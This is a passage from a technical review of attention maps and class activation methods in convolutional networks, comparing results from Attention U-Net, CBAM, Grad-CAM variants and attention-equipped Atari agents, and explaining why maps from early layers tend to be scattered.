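Most of the improvement came with the first level. Adding the third level lowered the error on CIFAR-100 by 0.22 percentage points but raised it on CIFAR-10 by 1.11. Both changes are larger than the spread between repeated runs, which was below 0.1 points for these networks. Attention may not explain all of the improvement from the first level, because the standard VGG also lacked the extra layers and the finer grids. In a 164-layer ResNet, adding attention raised the error slightly, by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.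 Jetley and colleagues suspect that the shortcuts in a ResNet already let useful early features through.

They also tested whether the maps could outline objects in photographs of airplanes, cars and horses. They multiplied the maps from the last two levels cell by cell, took the square root, rescaled the result and applied an automatically chosen threshold to get a mask. The score is the overlap between the mask and the object, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. The figures for the three networks in the table are for versions trained on CIFAR-10.

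| Source of the mask | Airplane | Car | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map, VGG | 10.1 | 19.8 | 29.6 |
| Trained attention at layers 10 and 13 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Trained attention at layers 7, 10 and 13 | 48.1 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Traditional saliency detection (better of two methods) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

The network with three levels outlined cars more than twice as well as the network with two, although it made more mistakes on CIFAR-10. Its mask did not include the layer-7 map, so attention at layer 7 must have changed what layers 10 and 13 learned.

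Traditional saliency detection, in the last row, looks for conspicuous regions in a photograph and uses no classifier, yet it scored higher than trained attention on airplanes and horses. A method can therefore score well on overlap with the object, which measures plausibility, without any information about the network.

### A coarse grid that weights a finer one

The vector $g$ contains no locations, so it can't direct attention to one side of an image. *Attention U-Net* (Oktay, Schlemper and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with a grid. The paper builds on the U-Net, a network that labels every point of a medical scan as belonging to an organ or not. A U-Net shrinks the scan through a series of layers and then enlarges it again, while skip connections carry the early, fine grids across to the enlarging half. *Attention U-Net* adds an attention gate to these connections, which weights each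 cell before passing it on. *Attention Gated Networks* (Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to classification.

Let $x_i$ be the channel values of the early layer at cell $i$, and $g_i$ those of a later, coarser layer at the same place. The gate computes

$$q_i = \psi^{T}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_x^{T} x_i + W_g^{T} g_i + b\big) + b_\psi \qquad\qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(q_i)$$

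The learned matrices $W_x$ and $W_g$ bring the two lists to the same length so that the gate can add them. After the ReLU, the learned weights $\psi$ reduce the list to one score. The terms $b$ and $b_\psi$ are learned constants. The sigmoid turns the score into the weight $\alpha_i$, which multiplies $x_i$. This gate avoids the peculiarity of the learned score because the ReLU comes between the addition and the final weighting. The effect of $g_i$ therefore depends on the values in $x_i$, and $g_i$ also varies from place to place.

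The gate uses context from the coarse layer, which has more of it, to filter the fine details. After $r$ pooling steps, the coarse grid is smaller by a factor of $2^r$ in each direction, so one of the two grids must be resized. Schlemper and colleagues allow the coarse grid to be enlarged by bilinear interpolation. To save computation, Oktay and colleagues instead shrink the early features to the coarse grid, compute the weights there, and enlarge the weights with trilinear interpolation, the three-dimensional version of bilinear.

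The grid on which the gate computes its weights limits how much detail the map can have. If the gate uses the coarse grid, the map has no more independent values than that grid has cells, even though it is applied to a finer layer. When the coarse grid has half the resolution in each of three dimensions, that is one weight for every eight fine cells. *Hybrid Context-Fusion Attention (CFA) U-Net and Clustering for Robust Seismic Horizon Interpretation* (2025) gives the formula with the coarse signal enlarged first, so each fine cell gets its own weight. Two maps labelled "Attention U-Net" can therefore be the same size but differ eightfold in their number of independent values.

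Schlemper and colleagues used a sigmoid instead of the softmax used by Jetley and colleagues. With a softmax, the thousands of grid cells covering a liver would have to share a fixed total, and applying softmax gates one after another leaves very few cells active. Schlemper and colleagues found that the gates trained better with a sigmoid for segmentation. For classification, the softmax was also often too sparse, so they used neither function. They instead subtracted the smallest value in the grid from every cell and divided by the total. The lowest cell in such a map is therefore always exactly zero, whether or not that location is relevant to the classification.

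### Results on ultrasound and CT scans

For classification, Schlemper and colleagues used ultrasound images from 2,694 pregnancy examinations. The network had to recognize 13 standard views, such as the kidneys or the femur, and separate them from background frames. They put attention gates at layers 11 and 14, just before pooling, and added a plain average of the final grid. In the smallest network, precision (the share of detections that are correct) rose from 0.878 to 0.916, and recall (the share of true cases found) rose from 0.922 to 0.929. In a network with four times as many channels, precision rose only from 0.924 to 0.931, and recall fell slightly.

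Schlemper and colleagues report that gates at the earliest layer were less effective, but give no figures for the comparison. They speculate that the first few layers represent only low-level features, which do not yet distinguish what deserves attention. This is a reasonable guess, and the CIFAR-10 result for layer 7 fits it, although the CIFAR-100 result does not. Oktay and colleagues left the first skip connection of their U-Net without a gate, following the advice of Jetley and colleagues.

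For segmentation, the researchers trained on 120 abdominal CT scans and tested on 30. The pancreas is hard to outline because it varies in shape and has little contrast with the tissue around it. They measured overlap with the Dice score, twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. The gates raised the score from 0.814 to 0.840. This gain did not come from size alone, since a plain U-Net with 10.4 million parameters scored 0.825, while the network with gates had 6.4 million parameters. On a second, public set of scans, where both networks learned from scratch, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.815 without gates and 0.821 with them.

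Both papers attribute the gains to gates suppressing irrelevant background. This should mainly reduce false positives, and on ultrasound it did. On the CT scans, however, precision barely changed (0.848 and 0.849) while recall rose from 0.806 to 0.841. The gates helped the network find more of the pancreas, which is useful but is a different effect from suppressing background.

The gate maps started out almost uniform, because the researchers had initialized the gates to let everything through, and narrowed towards the organ boundaries during training. Coarser gates gave rough outlines of organs and finer gates refined them. Each gate also multiplies the training signal passing back through it, so the early layers learn mostly from cells that already have high weights. Part of the sharpening may therefore come from the gates reinforcing their existing weights.

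Schlemper and colleagues converted the attention maps for ultrasound images into boxes and compared these with hand-drawn boxes. The average overlap was 0.73 for the kidneys but only 0.31 for the femur and for the profile of the face. By the usual standard of an overlap above 0.5, 92% of the kidney boxes were correct, compared with 2% of the femur boxes and none of the profile boxes. The researchers point out that parts of the femur and profile also appear in background frames, so those parts don't help in recognizing the view and should not be highlighted in the map. They then proposed a looser standard, half of the best overlap reached for each view, by which 80% of the profile boxes were correct.

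They may well be right about the femur, but a map that highlighted something irrelevant would overlap just as poorly with the box.

### Gates in every block

Other designers added attention throughout the network. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, weighted only the channels. Their module averages each feature map over all its cells, feeds the averages $z$ through two small fully connected layers, and multiplies each feature map by the resulting weight:

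$$s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $s$ holds one weight per channel, so the module yields no spatial map. The module cut the error of a ResNet-50 on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset from 23.30% to 22.28%. When Hu and colleagues removed the averaging and computed the weights separately at each cell, the error was 22.93%, so most of the benefit depended on information from the whole image.

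The channel weights still show how attention changes with depth. Hu and colleagues compared them for goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs, using 50 images of each. The average weights were nearly identical for all four classes in early blocks and differed in later ones. In one of the last blocks, most of the weights were close to one, so the module did almost nothing there. If spatial weights behave similarly, an early map will contain little that is specific to the network's answer.

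Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, added a spatial step after the channel step. CBAM, the convolutional block attention module, takes the average and the maximum over all channels at each cell. This gives two grids, and a 7 × 7 convolution followed by a sigmoid turns them into one grid of weights:

$$M_s = \sigma\big(f^{7\times 7}([\text{average};\ \text{maximum}])\big)$$

A ResNet-50 with CBAM in each of its 16 blocks produces 16 spatial attention maps for one image, from 56 × 56 cells down to 7 × 7. Each map is computed from two numbers per cell, using only 98 kernel weights. The two numbers record how strongly the cell responded but not which features it responded to, except insofar as the channel step has already strengthened or weakened some features. Guo and colleagues add that the convolution covers a limited area, which is a small part of a 56 × 56 grid.

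The spatial step also contributed little to accuracy. The plain ResNet-50 had an error of 24.56%. CBAM's channel step alone lowered it to 22.80%, and adding the spatial step lowered it to 22.66%. The only part of the module that yields a map therefore accounts for 0.14 of the 1.90 points gained. The module also sits inside the block, before the shortcut adds back the block's input. A weight of zero removes what the block computed at a cell, but the cell's earlier values continue unweighted. A blue area on such a map therefore does not mean that the network ignored that part of the image.

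Woo and colleagues illustrated their gains with Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer of three networks: a plain ResNet-50, one with squeeze-and-excitation and one with CBAM. They could not have compared the three using spatial attention weights, which only the CBAM network has. Its Grad-CAM maps covered the objects better, and the researchers conjectured that better use of features explained its higher accuracy. These selected pictures are evidence about a network that contains CBAM, but they don't show whether CBAM's own weights explain anything.

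Pedro and Oliveira (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Attention and Self-Attention Mechanisms*, also used Grad-CAM to examine networks with attention modules, here for classifying skin lesions. In a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, CBAM raised accuracy, averaged over the classes, from 0.522 to 0.566, but in one pretrained on ImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 0.647 to 0.595. The Grad-CAM maps looked more focused with the modules, but they came from a network trained from scratch, where the modules had helped.

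### How recent work reads the weights

Later researchers have been more willing to show the attention weights themselves. *Interpretable Plant Leaf Disease Detection Using Attention-Enhanced CNN* (2025) adds CBAM to all five stages of a VGG-16 and shows the five maps for diseased grape leaves. The paper describes the maps as progressively better focused and as making the network more interpretable. A VGG has no shortcut connections, so a low weight does weaken the features at that position, but a rescaled heatmap does not show how low the weight is.

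*Demystifying Deep Learning-based Brain Tumor Segmentation with 3D UNets and Explainable AI* (2025) takes weights from the topmost skip connection of an Attention U-Net and interprets high values as marking features with a greater role in the prediction. That connection has the finest grid, so its map is the most detailed, but Oktay and colleagues left it without a gate because its features were too simple. The paper gives the softmax formula of Jetley and colleagues for the weights, while the original Attention U-Net uses a sigmoid, so it is unclear how to read the values.

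Segmentation calls for further caution because a saliency map that closely follows the target's outline mostly repeats the network's output. *Attention-ResUNet for Automated Fetal Head Segmentation* (2026) compares saliency maps of networks with and without attention gates. The maps from the gated networks stayed within the outline of the head, and the paper concludes that the network's decisions are transparent and suitable for regulatory approval. But a map that follows the head's outline would look much the same whether the network had relied on the skull's edge or on some artefact beside it.

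Some papers describe what an attention module does without isolating its effect. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) places CBAM only after the last convolutional layer and describes its spatial step as localizing tumours while suppressing the skull, but leaves the comparison with and without CBAM for future work. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) classes blocks like CBAM as interpretable by construction, but warns that the spatial mask is often biased towards the predicted class.

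Others follow Woo and colleagues in applying Grad-CAM to networks with built-in attention. *Attention Xception UNet (AXUNet)* (2025) does so at several depths of a network that outlines brain tumours. In one patient, the shallower layers' heatmap showed the small, actively growing part of the tumour, but the deeper layers' heatmap was blank there. However, the map from the first attention module also highlighted the grooves of the brain and the fluid around it, which are bright in the type of scan used, with or without a tumour.

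## Why maps from early layers are scattered

Early layers have the finest grids, yet their maps are usually the least useful. In *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) computed Grad-CAM maps at each of the five stages of a VGG-16 and measured how well they overlapped with the outlines of the objects. From the first stage to the last, the overlap was 10.1%, 10.9%, 11.7%, 14.0% and 25.3%. The network and its answers were the same each time, so the difference comes from the maps. Selvaraju and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 200-layer ResNet. Their maps located a cat and a dog correctly throughout the last set of blocks but failed in earlier sets.

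Four causes contribute to the scatter, and only two of them affect both kinds of attention map.

| Cause | Trained attention | Class activation maps |
|---|---|---|
| Early features occur all over the image | Yes | Yes |
| Each cell depends on a small area | Yes, unless the module adds wider context | Yes |
| Softmax spreads the weight over many cells | Only if the module uses softmax | No |
| Averaged gradients cancel out | No | Grad-CAM and similar methods |

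### Features that occur all over the image

An early feature map records edges, colours or simple textures, few of which belong to a single class. Suppose a channel responds to vertical edges and the photograph shows a dog in front of a fence. The channel has high values along the dog's legs and every fence post. Grad-CAM applies one weight to the whole channel, so the legs and the posts brighten or fade together. Trained attention computes its scores from the same channels, so it has just as much difficulty separating the two.

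The problem also appeared in a study of brain scans. In *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks*, Dubost, Adams and colleagues (2019) trained networks using only the number of enlarged perivascular spaces, which are tiny fluid-filled gaps around blood vessels, in each brain region. They then used attention maps to locate the gaps. Grad-CAM maps from the first layers highlighted large brain structures and did not help locate the gaps.

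Dubost and colleagues mention this briefly without giving numbers, but one of their baselines comes close to measuring it. They used the scan's brightness as a map, which amounts to a map from before the first layer. The table compares it with Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Higher scores mean a map found more of the gaps with fewer false alarms.

| Brain region | Brightness of the scan | Grad-CAM, last layer |
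|---|---|---|
| Midbrain | 87.1 | 79.8 |
| Hippocampi | 8.3 | 80.1 |
| Basal ganglia | 61.7 | 70.6 |
| Centrum semiovale | 4.7 | 51.5 |

The gaps are bright in these scans. In the midbrain, almost nothing else is bright once the researchers have masked out the surrounding fluid, so brightness alone is enough to locate the gaps very well. In the hippocampi and the centrum semiovale, other bright structures cause many false positives. A simple feature can therefore locate a target if nothing else in the image shares that feature, but this is rarely true of everyday photographs.

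Dubost and colleagues also designed a network that enlarges its late feature maps, combines them with early ones and processes the result further before computing a class activation map at full resolution. It scored 85.8 in the hippocampi, better than Grad-CAM on a grid half as fine, and about the same as Grad-CAM in the basal ganglia and the centrum semiovale. The poor quality of the early maps was therefore not due to their fine grid.

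Early attention can also be useful without marking the object. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Attention Network for Image Classification*, give the example of a hot-air balloon. In their network, an early grid of weights, called a mask, weakens the response to the blue of the sky, while a later mask highlights the lower part of the balloon. Reducing the background is a sensible use of colour features, but someone who expects every map to outline the balloon would mistake the early mask for a failure.

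### Cells that depend on too few pixels

A combination of 64 channels might separate the dog from the fence even if no single channel does, but the receptive field sets a stricter limit. Each cell in VGG-16's conv1_2 depends on only 5 × 5 pixels. If a patch of that size on the edge of the dog's ear is identical to one on the edge of a fence post, every channel has the same value at both cells, however the network is trained.

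Let $z_i$ be the list of channel values at cell $i$, and suppose that a method computes the map by applying the same function $f$ to each cell's own list. Then

$$z_i = z_j \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(z_i) = f(z_j)$$

Jetley and colleagues' learned score works this way, and so does Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's channel weights depend on the whole image but are the same for every cell, so the ear and the fence post still get the same value.

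A map can separate the two cells only if it uses information from elsewhere in the image. The attention gates of Schlemper and colleagues get this information from a coarser layer, but they were still less effective at the earliest layer. Wang and colleagues instead built a small network inside each attention module. For a 56 × 56 grid, this network applies max pooling three times, down to 7 × 7, then enlarges the result back to 56 × 56 by bilinear interpolation. Each weight on the fine grid therefore reflects a wide area of the image, and shortcuts between the shrinking and enlarging halves preserve some of the detail.

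Wang and colleagues tested this design by replacing it with ordinary convolutions that never shrink the grid and take the same amount of computation. The error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.52% to 6.48%, so wider context evidently made the attention more useful for classification. The experiment compared error rates rather than maps, so it is only indirect evidence about scatter.

### Softmax on a large grid

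Trained attention that uses a softmax has an additional problem on fine grids. Suppose that one cell scores 3 and all the others score 0. On a grid of $N$ cells, the high-scoring cell gets the weight

$$a = \frac{e^3}{e^3 + (N-1)}, \qquad e^3 \approx 20.1$$

If one cell has a score of 3 and all the others have a score of 0, a softmax gives that cell a weight of 0.295 on a 7 × 7 grid (49 cells) and 0.006 on a 56 × 56 grid (3,136 cells). The cell still has 20 times the weight of any other, but the combined weight of the others rises from 70.5% to 99.4% of the total. If the network uses the fine grid's weights to average the cells, the result is close to a plain average of the whole grid. To keep a weight of 0.295 on the fine grid, the cell would need a score of about 7.2.

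The example overstates the problem for large objects. An area that fills one cell of the 7 × 7 grid fills 64 cells of the 56 × 56 grid, and if all 64 score 3, together they hold 0.295 of the weight, the same share as the single cell. The dilution matters when only a few isolated cells score high, which is more likely in early layers, where a cell may respond to a single corner. A softmax can also concentrate weight in too few cells. Schlemper and colleagues found their softmax maps too sparse, which happens when the gaps between scores are large.

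The vivid speckle of many early maps appears only when the softmax receives nearly equal scores and the software rescales the resulting weights for display. Suppose the scores on the 56 × 56 grid are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The weights then range from about 0.000303 to 0.000335, so the network treats all the cells almost alike. Rescaling turns the lowest weight into 0 and the highest into 1, so the heatmap runs from blue to red. If one cell scored 3 instead, all the others would fall below 0.006 on the rescaled map and look uniformly blue. Rescaling also exaggerates small differences in class activation maps.

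### Gradients that cancel out

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all cells. In the networks that CAM requires, this loses nothing, because the gradient in the last convolutional layer is the same at every cell. In early layers, the gradient varies from cell to cell, and averaging removes that variation. For example, an edge on a dog may raise the score for "dog" while the same kind of edge on a fence lowers it, but Grad-CAM gives both the same weight.

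For example, a channel might detect blue on a grid with two cells at the top of the picture and two at the bottom. If the class is "airplane", blue at the top is probably sky and raises the score, while blue at the bottom is probably water and lowers it. The table shows how three methods handle this channel.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel value | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
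| Gradient | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LayerCAM | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

The average gradient is zero, so the channel disappears from the Grad-CAM map, even though a change at any of the four cells would change the score. LayerCAM and HiResCAM avoid this by multiplying each cell's value by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

$$\text{LayerCAM:}\quad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{HiResCAM:}\quad H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

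*LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) presents a method designed to give reliable maps at different depths. The method ignores negative gradients, so its maps show only evidence for the class. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) introduces HiResCAM, which keeps negative gradients, although software usually sets negative cells to zero for display.

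Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM matches the network's computation under two conditions. The network must have exactly one fully connected layer after its convolutional layers, and the map must come from the last convolutional layer. The class score is then

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

where $b^c$ is a constant and $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ is the learned weight for channel $k$ at that cell. The gradient at each cell is simply this weight, so the cells of the HiResCAM map add up to the class score minus the constant. On networks that suit CAM, such as ResNets, HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM, apart from a constant factor.

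The proof doesn't apply to the standard VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin point out that it doesn't apply to early layers of any network either. HiResCAM still avoids the cancellation in early layers, but nobody has shown that its maps from those layers highlight only what the network used.

Several experiments suggest how much the cancellation matters. In one, Selvaraju and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the gradients, which cannot cancel. The share of ImageNet objects that Grad-CAM failed to locate fell slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%, although the maps looked a bit worse. Using absolute values also introduces a new problem, because it treats evidence against the class as evidence for it.

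Dong and colleagues dropped the negative gradients before averaging. This raised the maps' overlap with the objects from 25.3% to 26.2% at the last stage of VGG-16, and from 21.6% to 26.9% for the sum of the maps from all five stages. The gain was much larger with the early stages included, which suggests that cancellation damages the early maps most. But this method still gives each channel a single weight, so in the airplane example, the blue channel would reappear with a weight of 0.5 and highlight the water as well as the sky.

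Weighting each cell separately, as LayerCAM does, seems to work better than giving each channel one weight, as the Grad-CAM variant Grad-CAM++ does. Domeniconi and colleagues applied both methods to the shallowest stage of several networks and scored the maps from 0 to 1 on a combination of compactness, consistency and the effect of altering the highlighted pixels. LayerCAM scored 0.52 against Grad-CAM++'s 0.37 on ResNet18, 0.58 against 0.47 on ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.28 against 0.22 on VGG11. LayerCAM's maps from that stage were still noisy, so the team multiplies early maps by later ones.

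Some of that noise comes from the gradients. Averaging them over the grid smooths out erratic values, and weighting each cell by its own gradient loses this smoothing. Applied to the input image, HiResCAM would multiply each pixel by its gradient. This is an older method, and Draelos and Carin describe its results as too noisy to be specific to a class.

In late layers, averaging can make a map look better. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on a version of ResNet-34 that meets the conditions of their proof. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped more with the objects (31.8% against 29.1%), and people usually judged them larger and smoother. But HiResCAM's maps were the faithful ones, so Grad-CAM's higher overlap only made its maps more plausible.

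### Poor features or poor weights

A class activation map from an early layer may be scattered because the feature maps contain nothing more focused, or because the method chose the wrong channels. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) argue in *Relevance-CAM* that gradients become noisy and discontinuous as they pass back through many layers (the "shattered gradients" problem). Like Grad-CAM, their method gives each channel one weight, but it computes that weight with relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the cells of each layer in turn. Both methods use the same feature maps, so any difference between their results comes from the weights, and comparing them offers a way to tell the two causes apart.

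The table gives the overlap with boxes around the objects in 2,000 ImageNet photographs, where 1 would be perfect.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Grid | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

At stage 1, better weights removed most of the difference between Grad-CAM's early and late maps. The early feature maps of ResNet-50 must therefore contain more information about the object's location than Grad-CAM shows.

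Better weights helped much less in VGG-16 than in ResNet-50. Lee and colleagues kept the half of each image with the highest map values, masked out the rest and measured how far the probability of the class fell. For maps from the last layer, it fell by 22% to 23% in both networks. For maps from the 28 × 28 grid, it fell by 75% with Grad-CAM and 39% with Relevance-CAM in ResNet-50, compared with 85% and 72% in VGG-16. The features themselves therefore appear to be the main problem in VGG-16.

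Receptive fields may explain part of this contrast. The two grids are the same size, but each cell depends on an area 99 pixels wide in ResNet-50 and 44 pixels wide in VGG-16 after the third pooling. The ResNet grid also comes after 22 convolutional layers, compared with seven for the VGG grid. "Early" therefore means something different in the two networks, even when their maps have the same resolution.

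Lee and colleagues conclude that even the first stage of ResNet-50 extracts class-specific information. In one photograph, their maps from that stage separated a zebra from an elephant. This is an easy case, since stripes are a texture. A picture of a magpie on a rod supports the conclusion less well. The maps from stages 3 and 4 highlighted only the bird, the stage 2 map began to include the rod, and the stage 1 map clearly highlighted both. Lee and colleagues suggest that the network associates magpies with the branches they often sit on, but the early channels may simply have responded to the strong edges of the bird and the rod.

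### An experiment in which early attention did best

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Features Analysis with Attention Networks*, found the opposite of the usual pattern. They added trained attention at an early, middle or late stage of Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet) and tested the three versions on CIFAR-10. Early attention gave the highest accuracy, 94.71%, compared with 94.55% for the middle stage, 94.23% for the late stage and 93.9% for the plain network. In the sample pictures, early attention also gave the cleanest heatmaps.

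The design of the attention module probably explains much of this. Xie and colleagues computed all their masks with the same structure, which shrinks the grid and enlarges it again, like the one Wang and colleagues used. An early mask could therefore draw on a wide area of the image instead of a small receptive field. The module also used a sigmoid instead of a softmax, and trained attention doesn't average gradients to make a map. That left only one of the four causes, the simplicity of early features, which the module's extra layers would also have reduced.

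The heatmaps from Xie and colleagues display the network's feature maps, not its attention weights, to show how attention changed the features. If an early mask weakens the background, later feature maps will look cleaner whether or not the mask itself does. The heatmaps are therefore evidence that early attention can help the network, but not that a map of early attention weights would be clean.

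The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, the gap between early and late attention is 48 pictures, and the gap between early and middle attention is 16. Chance alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and Xie and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They also did not test early attention without the wide context, which would have shown whether the shared structure was responsible for the result.

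## The trade-off measured in game-playing agents

Atari video games are a cleaner test of the trade-off than photographs. A network that plays a game, called an agent, receives the screen as an image and chooses a joystick move. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which it plays the game many times and training adjusts its weights so that moves leading to more points become more likely.

The usual network for these games has only three convolutional layers, so researchers can add attention to any of them and retrain the agent many times. They can then measure how much each design lowers the game score, which is sometimes by thousands of points. Researchers have also recorded where people look while playing the same games.

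### Three grids for one small screen

The standard network dates from 2015 and has about 1.7 million parameters, roughly an eightieth as many as VGG-16. Its input is a greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels, shrunk from a screen of 160 × 210. The table shows the spacing and receptive fields calculated for its unpadded convolutions. The last column gives the smallest number of cells whose receptive fields together cover the whole image.

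| Layer | Kernel, stride | Grid | Spacing (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) | Share of the image per cell | Cells needed to cover the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 4 | 20 × 20 | 4 | 8 | 0.9% | 121 of 400 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 9 × 9 | 8 | 20 | 5.7% | 25 of 81 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 7 × 7 | 8 | 36 | 18.4% | 9 of 49 |

The third layer has a stride of one, so its cells are no further apart than those of the second. They still locate things less precisely, because each depends on an area more than three times as large.

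The network receives four such images at once, made from eight frames of the game. An attention map has only one value per location for all four images, so a moving ball can show up as a streak.

### Attention after the last, the first or every layer

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added trained attention to the standard network. Their main design, Sparse, puts the attention module after the third convolutional layer. The parameter counts they report match a module of two 3 × 3 convolutions, which turn the channels at each cell into a score $s_i$. The weight is then

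$$a_i = \ln(1 + e^{s_i})$$

This function, called softplus, is always positive and has no upper limit, and the weights need not add up to a fixed total. When the researchers divided the weights by their sum, the score fell from 2,440 to 1,161 in Seaquest and from 5,421 to 3,409 in Ms. Pac-Man, but hardly changed in BeamRider.

The researchers trained five agents for each combination of design and game, each from a different random starting point and for 50 million steps. Every agent then played 8,192 games, and the table shows the average scores.

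| Design | BeamRider | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 6,949 | 618 | 3,808 | 4,874 | 1,920 | 3,867 |
| Sparse (attention after layer 3) | 6,634 | 624 | 5,094 | 5,421 | 2,440 | 9,359 |
| Attention after layer 1 | 7,468 | 640 | 4,942 | 4,720 | 2,181 | 9,395 |
| Attention after every layer | 6,588 | 633 | 5,950 | 4,978 | 2,083 | 2,855 |
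| Sparse with sum-pooling | 3,356 | 520 | 1,917 | 4,317 | 1,150 | 1,847 |
| Dense with sum-pooling | 866 | 532 | 2,114 | 4,977 | 1,368 | 1,549 |

Moving the attention module made little difference to the scores. The averages differed more in Space Invaders, but they are weak evidence of a difference because the results varied so much (the standard deviation for Sparse was 13,230). In Breakout, the bricks run out at 864 points, which limits how far apart good agents can score. On a version with endless bricks, the first four designs in the table still scored between 652 and 689.

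The maps did change. Nikulin and colleagues drew them by spreading each cell's weight over its receptive field and adding the weights where fields overlapped. Maps from the third layer were very coarse. Maps from the first layer were less coherent, even though each cell there depends on only 8 × 8 pixels. Their incoherence is consistent with the scattered maps from early layers of image classifiers. The sum of the maps from all three layers was very blurry, perhaps because of the overlaps. A pixel near the middle lies in up to 25 of the third layer's receptive fields but only four of the first layer's, so the coarse map dominates the sum unless its weights are much smaller.

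The researchers judged these maps by eye. An unchanged score is not evidence that a map is informative, because a module whose weights are all zero multiplies every cell by the same number, 0.69, and the agent can then play as well as it would without attention.

### The price of a crisp map

Nikulin and colleagues also built a network called Dense, whose last convolutional layer has small, closely spaced receptive fields. Its maps were crisp and easy to read. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, they highlighted the oxygen bar as the air ran out. But Dense scored much lower than Sparse, averaging 866 in BeamRider compared with 6,634 for Sparse.

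Dense's lower scores may not be due to its sharper maps, because it also differed from Sparse in another way. Connecting every number in a fine grid to the next layer takes a lot of memory. With 64 channels and the 512 outputs of the standard network's next layer, a 7 × 7 grid needs 1.6 million weights and a 20 × 20 grid needs 13 million. To fit Dense into memory, the researchers used sum-pooling, which adds up each channel over the whole grid after the attention weights have been applied. That leaves one number per channel and discards the locations, though an agent playing Breakout needs to know where the ball is.

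To see how much of the loss came from sum-pooling, they added it to Sparse as well. The BeamRider score fell to 3,356, so sum-pooling alone accounts for more than half of the drop in that game, and for nearly all of the drop in the others. With sum-pooling in both networks, Dense scored slightly higher than Sparse in four of the six games.

BeamRider is also an awkward game to rely on. Nikulin and colleagues retrained an older attention design by Yang and colleagues, which has no sum-pooling and was about as large as the standard network, and it scored only 583. Agents evidently fail at BeamRider for reasons unrelated to a fine grid. Nobody ran Dense without sum-pooling, so it is unclear whether a finer grid lowers the score at all. The experiment does show that a fine grid takes more memory and that one way of saving that memory is harmful.

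Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, found a way to sum over the grid and still keep the locations. Their agent works on the full-size screen with a grid of 27 × 20 cells. Before the summing, it attaches 64 fixed numbers to every cell as a code for the cell's position. For row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid with $h$ rows and $w$ columns, a typical one is

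$$S_{ij} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi u i}{h}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi v j}{w}\Big)$$

where $u$ and $v$ differ from one number to the next. If nearly all the attention is on one cell, the weighted sum contains nearly that cell's code, and the agent can work out where the cell was.

Over 57 games, this agent reached a median of 407% of a human player's score, compared with 285% for a deeper network without attention. In BeamRider, it scored 133% to the deeper network's 172%, which is lower but not a collapse. The agent also had a memory of earlier frames, which the deeper network lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the position codes. Still, the results suggest that the lost locations are a more likely cause of Dense's low scores than the fine grid.

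The memory also determines where the agent attends. At every step it produces four lists of numbers, called queries, and the agent compares each query with every cell to get four attention maps. Mott and colleagues also tested fixed queries, which work much like the learned score that Jetley and colleagues used for photographs. With this change, the median over seven games fell from 541% to 275%.

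### Comparing the maps with human gaze

*Atari-HEAD* (2019) is a public dataset of the eye movements of people playing 20 Atari games. It also includes networks that predict where a player will look. At normal speed, people's eye movements are too rushed to be a useful reference, so the games advanced almost frame by frame to give players time to look.

Nikulin and colleagues compared their maps with these recordings in five games, using several measures. Normalized scanpath saliency rescales a map to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averages its values at the pixels people looked at, so chance level is zero. Shuffled AUC measures how often the map is higher at those pixels than at pixels people looked at in other frames. Chance level is 0.5, and a perfect map scores 1. The table shows the shuffled AUC for both of their designs and for two older ones they retrained,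 DAQN and RS-PPO (their version of the design by Yang and colleagues).

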